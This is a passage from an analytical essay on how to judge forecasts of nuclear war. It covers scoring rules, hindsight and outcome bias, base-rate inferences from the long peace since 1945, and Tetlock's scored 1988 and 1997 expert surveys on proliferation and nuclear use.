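Over all the cases the extremist scores by far the worst, but on the highest 5% he scores best. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and were judged by the log score. It disappeared when they made the numbers much more predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicted most of the extreme cases. Wars are hard to predict, so people who judge war forecasts only on the extreme cases should expect the reversal.

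A collection of catastrophes that never happened has the opposite bias. Suppose forecasters issue a hundred unrelated warnings at 20% each, and 20 of the disasters happen, so the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. A critic who examines only the 80 disasters that didn't happen may call them alarmists. Another critic, looking at the 20 that did, will complain that the forecasters thought each of them unlikely. Both critics have their facts right but have left out the cases that would change their minds.

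As a remedy, Tichy recommends a calibration check, which groups cases by forecast instead of by outcome. In this example, that means putting all hundred warnings together and counting 20 disasters. For historical catastrophe estimates, it means looking for every warning of a given strength, including those that came true, before drawing any conclusion from those that did not.

Forecasters who know how critics select cases can also take advantage of it. Tichy describes a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis every year. Nobody checks the forecast while the economy is doing well, and if a crisis comes he can look forward to television interviews and book sales. The general result in *Forecaster's Dilemma* is that a proper scoring rule stops being proper when the judge gives some outcomes more weight than others. If wars count *w* times as much as peaceful endings, a forecaster who believes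 the chance of war is *p* gets the best expected score by saying

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If *p* is one in three, her best forecast is 83% when wars count ten times as much as nonoccurrences, and about 5% when they count a tenth as much. If critics look only at disasters that didn't happen, *w* is zero and her best forecast is 0%.

### Whether the crisis had a true probability

Phrases like "if the true chance is 30%" assume that a single event has a true chance. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff doubted that anyone could establish one for nuclear war. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, imagines someone who claims that thermonuclear war in the 1960s had no chance of happening, or a 7% chance, or a 98.6% chance, and asks who could prove that person wrong. He thought the only wrong estimate was 100%. He was right that the other estimates can't be disproved,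 but he understated the evidence from peace, which was 66 times as probable on the 7% estimate as on the 98.6% one.

Whether Kennedy's figure could have been true depends on what probabilities are, and philosophers have three main answers.

On the frequency view, which the mathematician Richard von Mises developed, a probability is the rate at which something happens over a long series of repetitions. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) points out that, on this view, an event nobody can repeat has no numerical probability. The October crisis happened once, so Kennedy's figure would be neither accurate nor inaccurate. A frequentist could look for the rate of war in a class of similar crises, but would have to choose the class. Dawid illustrates the difficulty with a man called Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. Sam's risk depends on whether he is compared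 with men of his age, with smokers of his age, or with smokers of his age who exercise, and each added detail shrinks the group until only Sam is left. Kennedy's crisis could likewise belong with all confrontations between nuclear powers, only those with a naval blockade, or only those in which one side was installing missiles close to the other, a class that might contain only the Cuban crisis.

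The philosopher Karl Popper worked extensively on the frequency view but gave it up, largely because he wanted to speak of the probability that one particular atom would decay. He proposed that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of the circumstances to produce a certain result. On this view, the situation in October 1962 had some tendency towards war, whether or not anyone could discover it, and Kennedy's estimate was either close to it or far from it. This is probably what most people have in mind when they ask whether he was right. But Dawid notes that there is little guidance on how to measure a propensity except through frequencies. Physicists can measure an atom's propensity to decay by watching millions of identical atoms, but nobody can rerun the crisis. It is also unclear which circumstances to hold fixed. The propensity for war may have been large given only the missiles and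 the blockade, but tiny if the circumstances also include Kennedy's caution and Khrushchev's willingness to withdraw.

Some people who give a probability may be reporting something like a propensity. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters often judge how strongly a situation pushes towards an outcome, based on hunches about the capabilities and intentions of those involved. Such a judgment has no natural maximum and no time limit, so converting it into a number between 0 and 1 is awkward. Kennedy's "between one in three and even" could be his way of saying that the crisis had been extremely dangerous. If so, it would be a mistake to take the difference between 33% and 25% seriously.

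On the third view, a probability is a degree of belief, so Kennedy's figure described his own uncertainty, and the absence of war could not show that it was false. Others could still criticize it by arguing that he overlooked information, that the figure did not fit with his other beliefs, or that his estimates were usually too high.

Dawid explains the firm basis for the last of these criticisms. Anyone who holds a full set of degrees of belief is committed to being certain that, in the long run, events will happen about as often as her probabilities imply. If they don't, she was wrong about something she was certain of, and her forecasts lose their authority. A stronger result is that if two forecasters work from the same information, and both remain calibrated on every subset of cases that could be picked out using it, their forecasts must eventually converge. A long enough record therefore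 almost determines what the individual probabilities should be, even if we don't assume that true chances exist. But this result applies to infinite sequences of forecasts, and Kennedy left only one estimate of one crisis.

The degree-of-belief view seems the most useful for the missile crisis, because scores and likelihood ratios need only what people said and what happened. A propensity theorist can use the same calculations. A strict frequentist has to refuse to assign a probability to a single crisis, which is consistent but doesn't help a president decide whether to order a blockade.

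### Judging an estimate after the fact

Anyone assessing Kennedy's estimate today knows that the crisis ended peacefully, which may affect how likely war seems to have been. Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on this effect, now known as hindsight bias. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the endings had happened, which was false for three of those groups. All the students then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been.

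In one group of English-speaking students, those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that ending from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who read that an ending had happened rated it more likely than those who did not know the ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

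He then told 80 other students the endings and asked them to answer as if they did not know them. This instruction barely helped, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher on average than students who did not know it. When 94 more students tried to guess how uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points.

Fischhoff also calculated that telling students an event had ended a certain way roughly doubled the odds they gave that ending. If knowing that war did not come had the same effect on someone who would have put the chance of war at one in three in October 1962, that person would now put it at about one in five. Kennedy's estimate would then look too high to them before anyone had scored it, and marking it down because war did not come would count the same outcome twice.

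Memory can go wrong in a similar way. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated how likely various events were to happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had not happened, they remembered giving it a lower probability than they had. This effect would have led Kennedy to remember the odds of war as lower than they had seemed to him during the crisis. The wish to tell a good story would have pushed him toward a higher figure, and there is no way to know which influence was stronger.

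Later attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's findings have had mixed results. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated his second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failures and one success. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants, a larger sample than Seda's. Hindsight bias may well be real, but Fischhoff's estimate of its size is unreliable.

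Experts may be especially prone to a related error when they have a theory that explains what happened. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) studied professional observers of world politics. Those who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A scholar who believes that nuclear deterrence made war practically impossible will probably find Kennedy's odds absurd and see the peace as confirmation.

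Outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by its result, differs from hindsight bias because it appears even when everyone knows the probabilities. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students read about a 55-year-old man whose heart condition kept him from working. Surgery would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in both versions. Across all matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time.

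Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so the experiment probably understated the bias. In the larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, each participant saw only one version, and the gap between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count. This makes outcome bias the better established of the two. It would make the same blockade look reckless if a war had followed, and it affects judgments of Kennedy's decisions at least as much as judgments of his odds.

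Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things the judge does not. If a patient dies, for example, the surgeon may have ignored a warning sign that nobody else saw. This justification is weaker for judging Kennedy by the outcome, because he secretly taped his advisers' deliberations and historians can listen to much of what he heard.

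## What eighty years without nuclear war can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, a span of 81 years by August 2026. One crisis that ends peacefully is only weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but a long run of years without one might be stronger evidence. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. He starts in 1955 and counts 66 tails in a row.

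If every year has the same independent chance of war, *p*, the chance of 81 quiet years is (1 − p)^81.

| Chance of war per year | Chance of war within ten years | Chance of 81 years without war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.0002 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.92 |

The run without nuclear war is strong evidence against very high estimates. It favours an annual risk of 1% over one of 10% by more than 2,000 to 1. If the chance of war had been 90% in every decade, the chance of the whole run would have been about eight in a billion. C. P. Snow's "certainty" was a similarly high estimate, but it covered only one decade and was conditional.

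Eighty years without nuclear war is weak evidence for choosing between low estimates of the annual risk. It favours 0.1% over 1% by only 2.1 to 1, about as much as the peaceful end of the missile crisis favoured Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's higher one. Even if no nuclear war occurs, the likelihood ratio will not reach 20 to 1 until about 2276. Yet the chance of nuclear war over a century is about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one.

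### An upper bound and two best guesses

A common way to summarise a run without any events is to ask how high the rate could be before the run became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the *p* that solves

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05

which gives 3.6% a year. A shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of trials, and 3/81 is 3.7%. Some of the 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks used this rule for nuclear war. The bound does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 3.6%. To say how likely any rate is, a forecaster needs a prior, meaning the probabilities she gave to the possible rates before looking at the record.

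The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a prior that treats every rate p between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After *n* years without a war, each rate has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average is 1/(n + 2). For 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. He wanted the answer not to depend on the scale used to express the rate. With this prior, the average is 0.5/(n + 1), or about 0.6% a year.

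Two respectable rules therefore differ by a factor of two on the same record. Neither prior describes what a sensible person believed in 1945. Laplace's prior implies a 91% chance of nuclear war within the first ten years, and Jeffreys's implies 82%. The chance that the annual rate is below 1% is only 1% under Laplace's prior and 6% under Jeffreys's. Anyone who thought nuclear war less likely than this in 1945 should end with a lower estimate than these rules give.

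The tournament shows how far forecasts can differ from the results of such rules when forecasters use other information. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among domain experts. Laplace's rule, applied to the 77 years then available, would have given 50%, and Jeffreys's about 29%. Neither rule accounts for the difficulty of killing a tenth of humanity even with nuclear weapons, which many participants stressed.

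Forecasters also have to choose when to start counting. Before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, no war could have had nuclear weapons on both sides. Starting the count in 1949 removes four years and barely changes the results. Counting the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as an event changes them much more. For *k* events in *n* years, the Laplace estimate of the annual probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the Jeffreys estimate is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

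| Start of the count | Years | Events | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945, after Nagasaki | 81 | 0 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| August 1949, first Soviet test | 77 | 0 | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1955, Hellman's choice | 71 | 0 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| August 1944, both bombings as one event | 82 | 1 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Participants in the tournament disagreed about whether to count the 1945 bombings. Most took the base rate as zero, because the bombings were far smaller than the catastrophe in question, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some seemed to treat the Second World War as an exception. One team reported that the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. It seems right to leave the bombings out of a forecast of war between nuclear powers, since Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But if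 the forecast covers any hostile use, leaving them out means starting the record just after the only known cases.

All these calculations also assume that the record is unbiased. Some philosophers disagree, because people can count years without nuclear war only if they have survived them.

### Quiet years and one crisis

The risk varied from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over the 66 years he considered, although it was only 0.13% of that time.

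Suppose that the chance of war was 0.1% in each of 80 quiet years and one in three in the year of the crisis. The chance of getting through all 81 years is

0.999^80 × 2/3 = 0.62

With Kennedy's higher figure, an even chance of war, the chance of 81 peaceful years is still 46%, so the long peace does not refute his estimate. With Bundy's 1% for the crisis, the chance is 91%. The ratio in Bundy's favour over Kennedy's lower figure is about 1.5 to 1, the same as for the crisis alone. The other 80 years do not help decide between the two estimates, because both men could have agreed about the risk in those years.

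A statistician who knew only the number of years without nuclear war might fit a constant risk of 0.6% a year, which also gives a 62% chance of no war, though no year in the example had that risk. The record limits the total risk across all the years. If the yearly probabilities add up to 3 or more, the probability of no war is below 5%, however the risk is spread. The record is therefore consistent with one crisis as dangerous as Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis was, or even several, but not with one every few years.

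Hellman knows that the risk varied but uses a constant rate because nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. This is reasonable for a long-run average, but the average then depends on how often major crises happen. He counts one major crisis in 66 years, which at the 95% confidence level is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year lies between an upper limit of 10% and a lower limit of 0.1%. The upper limit comes from the years without nuclear war and is cautious, since 66 such years would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance at 10% a year. The lower limit needs a different argument, because quiet years are always most probable at a rate of zero. Hellman reasons that at 0.1% a year the world could expect to last about a thousand years, with about 15 major crises in that time, and that at least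 one would probably end in nuclear war. At least one war is 99.8% likely if each crisis has a one-in-three chance of causing it, but only 14% likely if each has a 1% chance. His lower limit therefore depends on rejecting Bundy's view of the missile crisis, which he does because of dangers that Washington learned about only later.

Changes in nuclear arsenals weaken the inference further. One country had nuclear weapons in August 1945, and nine did by 2006. Stanford University's handout dates the era of deterrence from about 1960 because arsenals were too small before then. Years in which nobody could have fought a large nuclear war can't show whether deterrence prevents one. Recent changes matter more to a forecaster today. If she thinks only the last 20 years resemble the present, her 95% upper bound rises from 3.6% to 14% a year. If she counts only the years since Russia's full-scale invasion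 of Ukraine in February 2022, she has four years without nuclear war, and the bound is 53% a year. Participants in the 2022 tournament also disagreed about this. One camp spread the risk evenly over time, while the other saw an unusually dangerous period.

The years are also not independent, because a crisis in one year can change the risk in later ones. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link. Fear from the crisis may partly explain why there has been no nuclear war since, so the years without one are poor evidence that the danger was small.

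Uncertainty about whether deterrence works at all has an even larger effect. If a forecaster in 1945 thought deterrence was equally likely to work perfectly or to fail at a rate of 20% a year, she would put the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 10%. At a constant risk of 10% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be 0.02%. Under her view it would be about 50%, the probability she gave to deterrence working perfectly, so the long peace hardly counts against her original estimate. It would count heavily against her if she still said 10% today, because a few decades of peace should have made her almost certain that deterrence works.

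Some evidence suggests that conflicts cluster in time. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between conflicts for given pairs of states follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. If conflicts occurred at a constant rate, the time since two states last fought would not affect their chance of fighting next year. Under a power law, that chance is higher for two states that fought last year than for two that have been at peace for fifty years, so a long peace between two states is itself a sign of lower risk. But peace between two old rivals is not much evidence that two new rivals will avoid war.

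### The statistics of the long peace

Researchers have had no nuclear war to study since 1945, so they have looked at large wars of every kind. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period after 1945 the "long peace" in 1986, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2011 that it belongs to a broad decline in violence. Others think the long peace may be luck. They can point to the historian H. T. Buckle, who cited nearly forty years of peace when he wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining. Cirillo and Taleb note in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* that the next century was the most murderous in history.

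The computer scientist Aaron Clauset published the most influential test in 2018. He explains it again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019), using the same data on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He builds on the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's claims that new wars begin at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Above about 7,000 deaths, Clauset's fit implies that for every ten wars that exceed a given size, about three exceed ten times that size. On this fit, enormous wars are rare, but a few quiet decades are not enough to dismiss the risk of one.

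Clauset calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. From 1823 to 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average, and from 1940 to 2003 every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the starting dates of the 95 wars and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. Of these simulated histories, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, like the one after 1940. He concludes that such a peace is typical even when the process that produces wars does not change.

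Clauset's 62% is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in 181 years, which allows for the possibility that people noticed the peace first and chose the period afterwards. For a question about nuclear weapons, though, anyone would have chosen 1945 beforehand, and the peace looks less ordinary when the period is fixed in advance. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, count 38 wars between states since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large ones is about 6%.

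Clauset also calculated how long the peace would have to last before it became statistically significant, meaning that fewer than 5% of simulated histories were as peaceful. It would take about 100 more years after 2003 if large wars continued at the post-war rate, and only a few decades less if there were none. The University of Colorado Boulder (2018) quotes the original paper's range as 100 to 140 years. Clauset told Nautilus that the time might be shorter with a model that included more information, such as who was fighting and why. There has since been another large war, in Ukraine, which falls outside his data.

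In his model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War happens on average once every 161 years. That rate implies a 6% chance of such a war in any ten years, so the RAND panel's estimate of 10% for "another major war" was not far from the historical average. It also implies a 60% chance of 81 years without one.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar view from a much longer record, 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Wars that killed at least 5 million were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. They therefore call sixty years without such a war "highly insufficient" to show that the risk has fallen. If these wars occurred at a constant average rate, the chance of sixty years without one would be about 52%. But when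 they scale past deaths up to today's world population, more old wars pass the threshold, the average gap falls to 35 years, and the chance falls to 18%. Their more careful conclusion is that the data favour neither side ("we cannot say"), though they sometimes write as if they had disproved the long peace.

The main reply is Spagat and van Weezel's *On the Decline of War* (2018). They complain that Cirillo and Taleb have refused to let other researchers see their data. They also object that a model fitted to two thousand years can hide a recent change. If a coin is fair for 500 tosses and then lands heads only 30% of the time for 65 more, it will still look nearly fair over all 565 tosses.

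Spagat and van Weezel use a list of 574 wars, including civil wars, and divide each war's deaths by world population. Of the 362 wars up to 1945, only the Second World War killed at least 781 people per 100,000. If each of the 212 later wars had a 1-in-362 chance of being as bad, the chance that none would be is 56%. For wars at least as bad as the First World War, the chance is 31%. Neither result is enough to reject the hypothesis that the chance of a war being this bad stayed the same after 1945. When they divide the wars at 1950 instead, they reject the hypothesis of no change for a wide range of war sizes, often at the 1% level.

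The later date helps their case because it puts two huge wars, the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese civil war, in the violent period. Other researchers who searched for a date also found 1950, so it does not look picked to suit the conclusion. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, identify it as the most likely turning point in Clauset's own dataset. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, find changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. Having so many candidate dates makes it harder to attribute the change to nuclear weapons.

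In a 2018 reply to Clauset on the University of Oslo's website, Hjort had earlier put the break at a different date, February 1965, during the Vietnam War. He gave a p-value of 0.007 for the difference in war sizes before and after, meaning that a difference at least that large would have a 0.7% chance of occurring if nothing had changed. That figure is too low because Hjort chose the date where the difference was clearest. His broader checks for a change at any date gave weaker results, including a p-value of 0.06, and he warns that the date is very uncertain.

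Much of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Spagat and van Weezel admit that they get nothing like their result without this adjustment. They defend it because they want to know how likely a random person is to die in war. Clauset objects that it assumes wars grow in proportion to the number of people in the world, as though doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Absolute deaths suit a forecast about 10 million deaths, while deaths as a share of population suit one about a tenth of humanity.

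Spagat and van Weezel's strongest objection is to treating 5% as a threshold for belief. If a hundred more peaceful years would be strong evidence against the theory that nothing changed, fifty would already be fairly strong evidence. They also point out that the data are just as consistent with the theory that wars above 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. Clauset accepts that his test can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one. The evidence probably leans towards some decline in the risk of dying in a large war, but it is too weak to show how much the chance of the very largest wars has fallen.

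Even a real decline in large wars might not last, because small wars can grow. Clauset and colleagues (2025) studied yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as to become ten times less deadly. They also found that very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. They had only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars between states, none of which involved the use of a nuclear weapon.

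## Nuclear forecasts scored a quarter of a century later

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a few dozen specialists and well-educated generalists for the probabilities of political events up to 25 years away and, in the case of nuclear war, over the next hundred years. The questions were a sideline to his much larger study of short-range forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment*, and few people expected anyone to forecast well that far ahead. The last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2024.

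Records like this are rare. When Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later helped fund the scoring, looked for old long-range forecasts to check, it found that many were too vague to judge and few included probabilities. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Tetlock's questions had deadlines and fairly clear definitions. Some of the events also happened, so it is possible to check whether the forecasters could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

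### The surveys and their scale

The 1988 survey had 13 participants and the 1997 survey had 34. Tetlock counted four of the 1988 participants as experts on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, because they said that a good portion of their careers had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997 he counted the 11 who rated their own expertise at 4 or 5 out of 5. He had asked people to choose those ratings only if they had written on the topic.

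Both times he listed 21 possible proliferators, nearly all of them countries. He asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added questions about national borders and asked how likely it was that someone would use at least one nuclear weapon in combat, and not just as a warning shot, within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. People answered anonymously, taking about a minute per country.

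The experts had to answer in multiples of 10%, from 0 to 100%. Some complained that this was too coarse for unlikely events, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of the answers, and each could stand for a chance of 4% or one in a million.

The average answers about nuclear war in 1997 were as follows.

| Group | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
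|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| 23 non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The published averages and spreads imply that about half the experts answered zero for the first ten years and the rest answered 10%. So none of them could have chosen the group's average of 5%, and because of rounding, their average belief could have been anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Williams and colleagues later cited the 50-year means as medians.

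Converted to a constant annual rate, the experts' averages stay between 0.5% and 0.7% for all four periods. The non-experts' averages fall from 1.4% a year over ten years to 0.5% over a hundred. Some non-experts may have started with a high number and not raised it enough for the longer periods, which Tetlock and colleagues think was common on the other questions. But disagreement among the non-experts about the annual risk would also make the rate calculated from their averages fall over longer periods.

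### The scores, and the scores if war had come

No country used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022. The experts' Brier scores averaged 0.01 over the 10-year and 25-year questions, and the non-experts' averaged 0.06.

This is weaker evidence for the experts than it looks. On average, the experts gave peace over the 25 years a probability of 0.89 and the non-experts gave it 0.82, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.09 to 1. Also, more than half of the non-experts' score comes from disagreement among them. Because the Brier score squares each error, a few high answers raise a group's average score a lot. If every non-expert had given the group's average answers, 13% and 18%, their score would have been about 0.02.

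Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores for two imaginary histories in which nuclear war did break out.

| History | Brier, experts | Brier, non-experts | Log, experts | Log, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war by 2022 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

An early war would have made both the 10-year and 25-year forecasts score badly. After a later war, the 10-year forecast would still have scored well and only the 25-year forecast badly, so the gap between the two groups would have been smaller. The experts would have done worse in both cases because they had given war a lower chance. Tetlock and colleagues note that this follows from logic, so no future study could overturn it. They add that one ill-timed nuclear war could end even the best forecasters' high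 standing.

We can use the rescoring to calculate how likely war had to be for the non-experts to have the better expected score, but not to determine which group was closer to the truth. The experts' Brier score was better by about 0.05 because there was no war, and would have been worse by 0.12 if war had come early. If we ignore later wars, the experts had the better expected score unless the chance of an early war was above roughly 30%, or about 17% with the log score. Both thresholds are higher than the non-experts' own average of 13%. Even if the non-experts' averages had been exactly right, the experts would have had the better expected score, because they disagreed less with one another.

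Tetlock and colleagues argue that judges should use the log score for extreme risks, because the Brier score penalizes forecasters too little for dismissing them. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Her expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than if she had said 1%, but her expected log score is 25% worse. This seems a good reason to prefer the log score when experts disagree about whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

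Their own data were poorly suited to log scoring, though. They treated every zero as 1% to avoid infinite scores, so a participant who answered zero would score 4.6 if war came. Treating zero as 0.1% would have raised that score to 6.9, and nobody knows which figure was closer to what the participant believed. They recommend a continuous scale for future surveys.

They also hope log scoring would give forecasters a "shared aversion to under-estimating existential threats". It would penalize carelessly low estimates more heavily but, like any proper scoring rule, it gives them no reason to overstate a risk.

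### Confidence in deterrence

In 1997 Tetlock also asked participants to rate nuclear deterrence on a nine-point scale from extremely fragile to extremely robust, and to say how many times the United States and the Soviet Union had come very close to nuclear war. Participants who rated deterrence as more robust reported fewer close calls (a correlation of −0.79). They also gave lower chances of war, with a correlation of −0.55 for the next ten years and −0.77 for the next hundred.

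People who had more confidence in deterrence tended to score better on the war questions, as did people who recalled fewer close calls. Confidence in deterrence had a correlation of −0.51 with the combined Brier score, where lower is better, and the number of close calls recalled had a correlation of 0.43.

When the event doesn't happen, lower forecasts always score better, so any opinion that goes with low forecasts will also go with good scores. The correlation between confidence in deterrence and scores therefore adds almost nothing to the correlation between confidence and forecasts, and it is little evidence that the confident group understood deterrence better. If a nuclear war had broken out in 2003, the respondents who thought deterrence was fragile would have scored better on the same 34 questionnaires.

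Peace is slight evidence that deterrence is robust. If one camp had put the chance of war over 25 years at 5% and the other at 30%, peace would be about 1.4 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second.

Views of deterrence had no correlation with how likely people thought proliferation was, so the confident group didn't simply give low numbers for everything. That counts in favour of the idea that they had some special insight. But the proliferation experts, who turned out to be much better than the non-experts at forecasting proliferation, were no more confident in deterrence, averaging 4.8 on the nine-point scale against the non-experts' 4.7. If their forecasting skill came with a better understanding of deterrence, one might expect them to lean one way or the other.

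The link has also been hard to find again. Williams and colleagues used similar wording in their 2024 survey but added a middle option. Experts who called deterrence inherently fragile gave higher median chances of nuclear catastrophe, while superforecasters showed the reverse pattern, and neither difference was statistically significant. This isn't an exact replication, because Williams and colleagues asked about at least 10 million deaths and Tetlock asked about any use of nuclear weapons in combat.

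### Questions on which something happened

Three of the countries on Tetlock's proliferation lists met his criterion for proliferation. India and then Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The table gives the average 25-year forecasts from the 1988 and 1997 surveys combined, as reported in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentators.

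| Country | Tested and declared? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

The experts gave higher chances than the non-experts to all three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and lower chances to most of those that did not. A general preference for high or low numbers could not produce both results. If none of the three had tested a weapon, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts on all three, and they might now look like alarmists.

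The Brier score can be split into parts that show why the war question could never have revealed this kind of skill:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and it is zero if they always happened or never did. Resolution measures how much more often events happened when a forecaster rated them likely than when she rated them unlikely, and higher is better. On the war question, no war followed any forecast, high or low, so uncertainty and resolution were zero for everyone. The whole score was calibration error, which for a single forecast is the square of the forecast probability.

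The experts' average Brier score on proliferation was 0.034 (0.002 for calibration error + 0.078 for outcome variability − 0.046 for resolution), and the non-experts' was 0.057 (0.003 + 0.076 − 0.023). The two groups were almost equally well calibrated, but the experts had twice the resolution.

Another way to measure discrimination is to compare a forecast for a country that went nuclear with one for a country that did not. In the 25-year forecasts, the experts gave the country that went nuclear the higher chance about 97% of the time, and the non-experts did so 89% of the time. This test needs at least one case of each kind, so it can't be run on the war question. When the experts put the chance above 50%, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, against 45% for the non-experts.

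If we treat each group's average as one forecaster's estimate, and the countries as independent, the 25-year proliferation outcomes favour the experts by between 6 and 7 to 1. The absence of nuclear war favoured them by only 1.09 to 1.

One objection is that many of the questions were easy, since anyone who read the news could rule out countries such as Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still score better when only the three countries that went nuclear count as hard. This test is poor because it selects cases by their outcome, which rewards anyone who gave high numbers. Their second check is more convincing: they say the experts still lead when Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya are added. A similar check uses the five countries that either group rated above 15% on average: India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. For these, the published averages and spreads imply 25-year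 Brier scores of about 0.19 for the experts and 0.28 for the non-experts. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

A more serious problem is that there were only three events, and Pakistan's tests followed India's. The main significance test treats 126 combinations of country, survey and period as independent, although North Korea's single nuclear test in 2006 determined the outcome of several of them. The experts' lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

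The lead does seem to hold under some alternative histories. It grew slightly when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as though Iran had built a bomb. It shrank but did not disappear when they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons as well.

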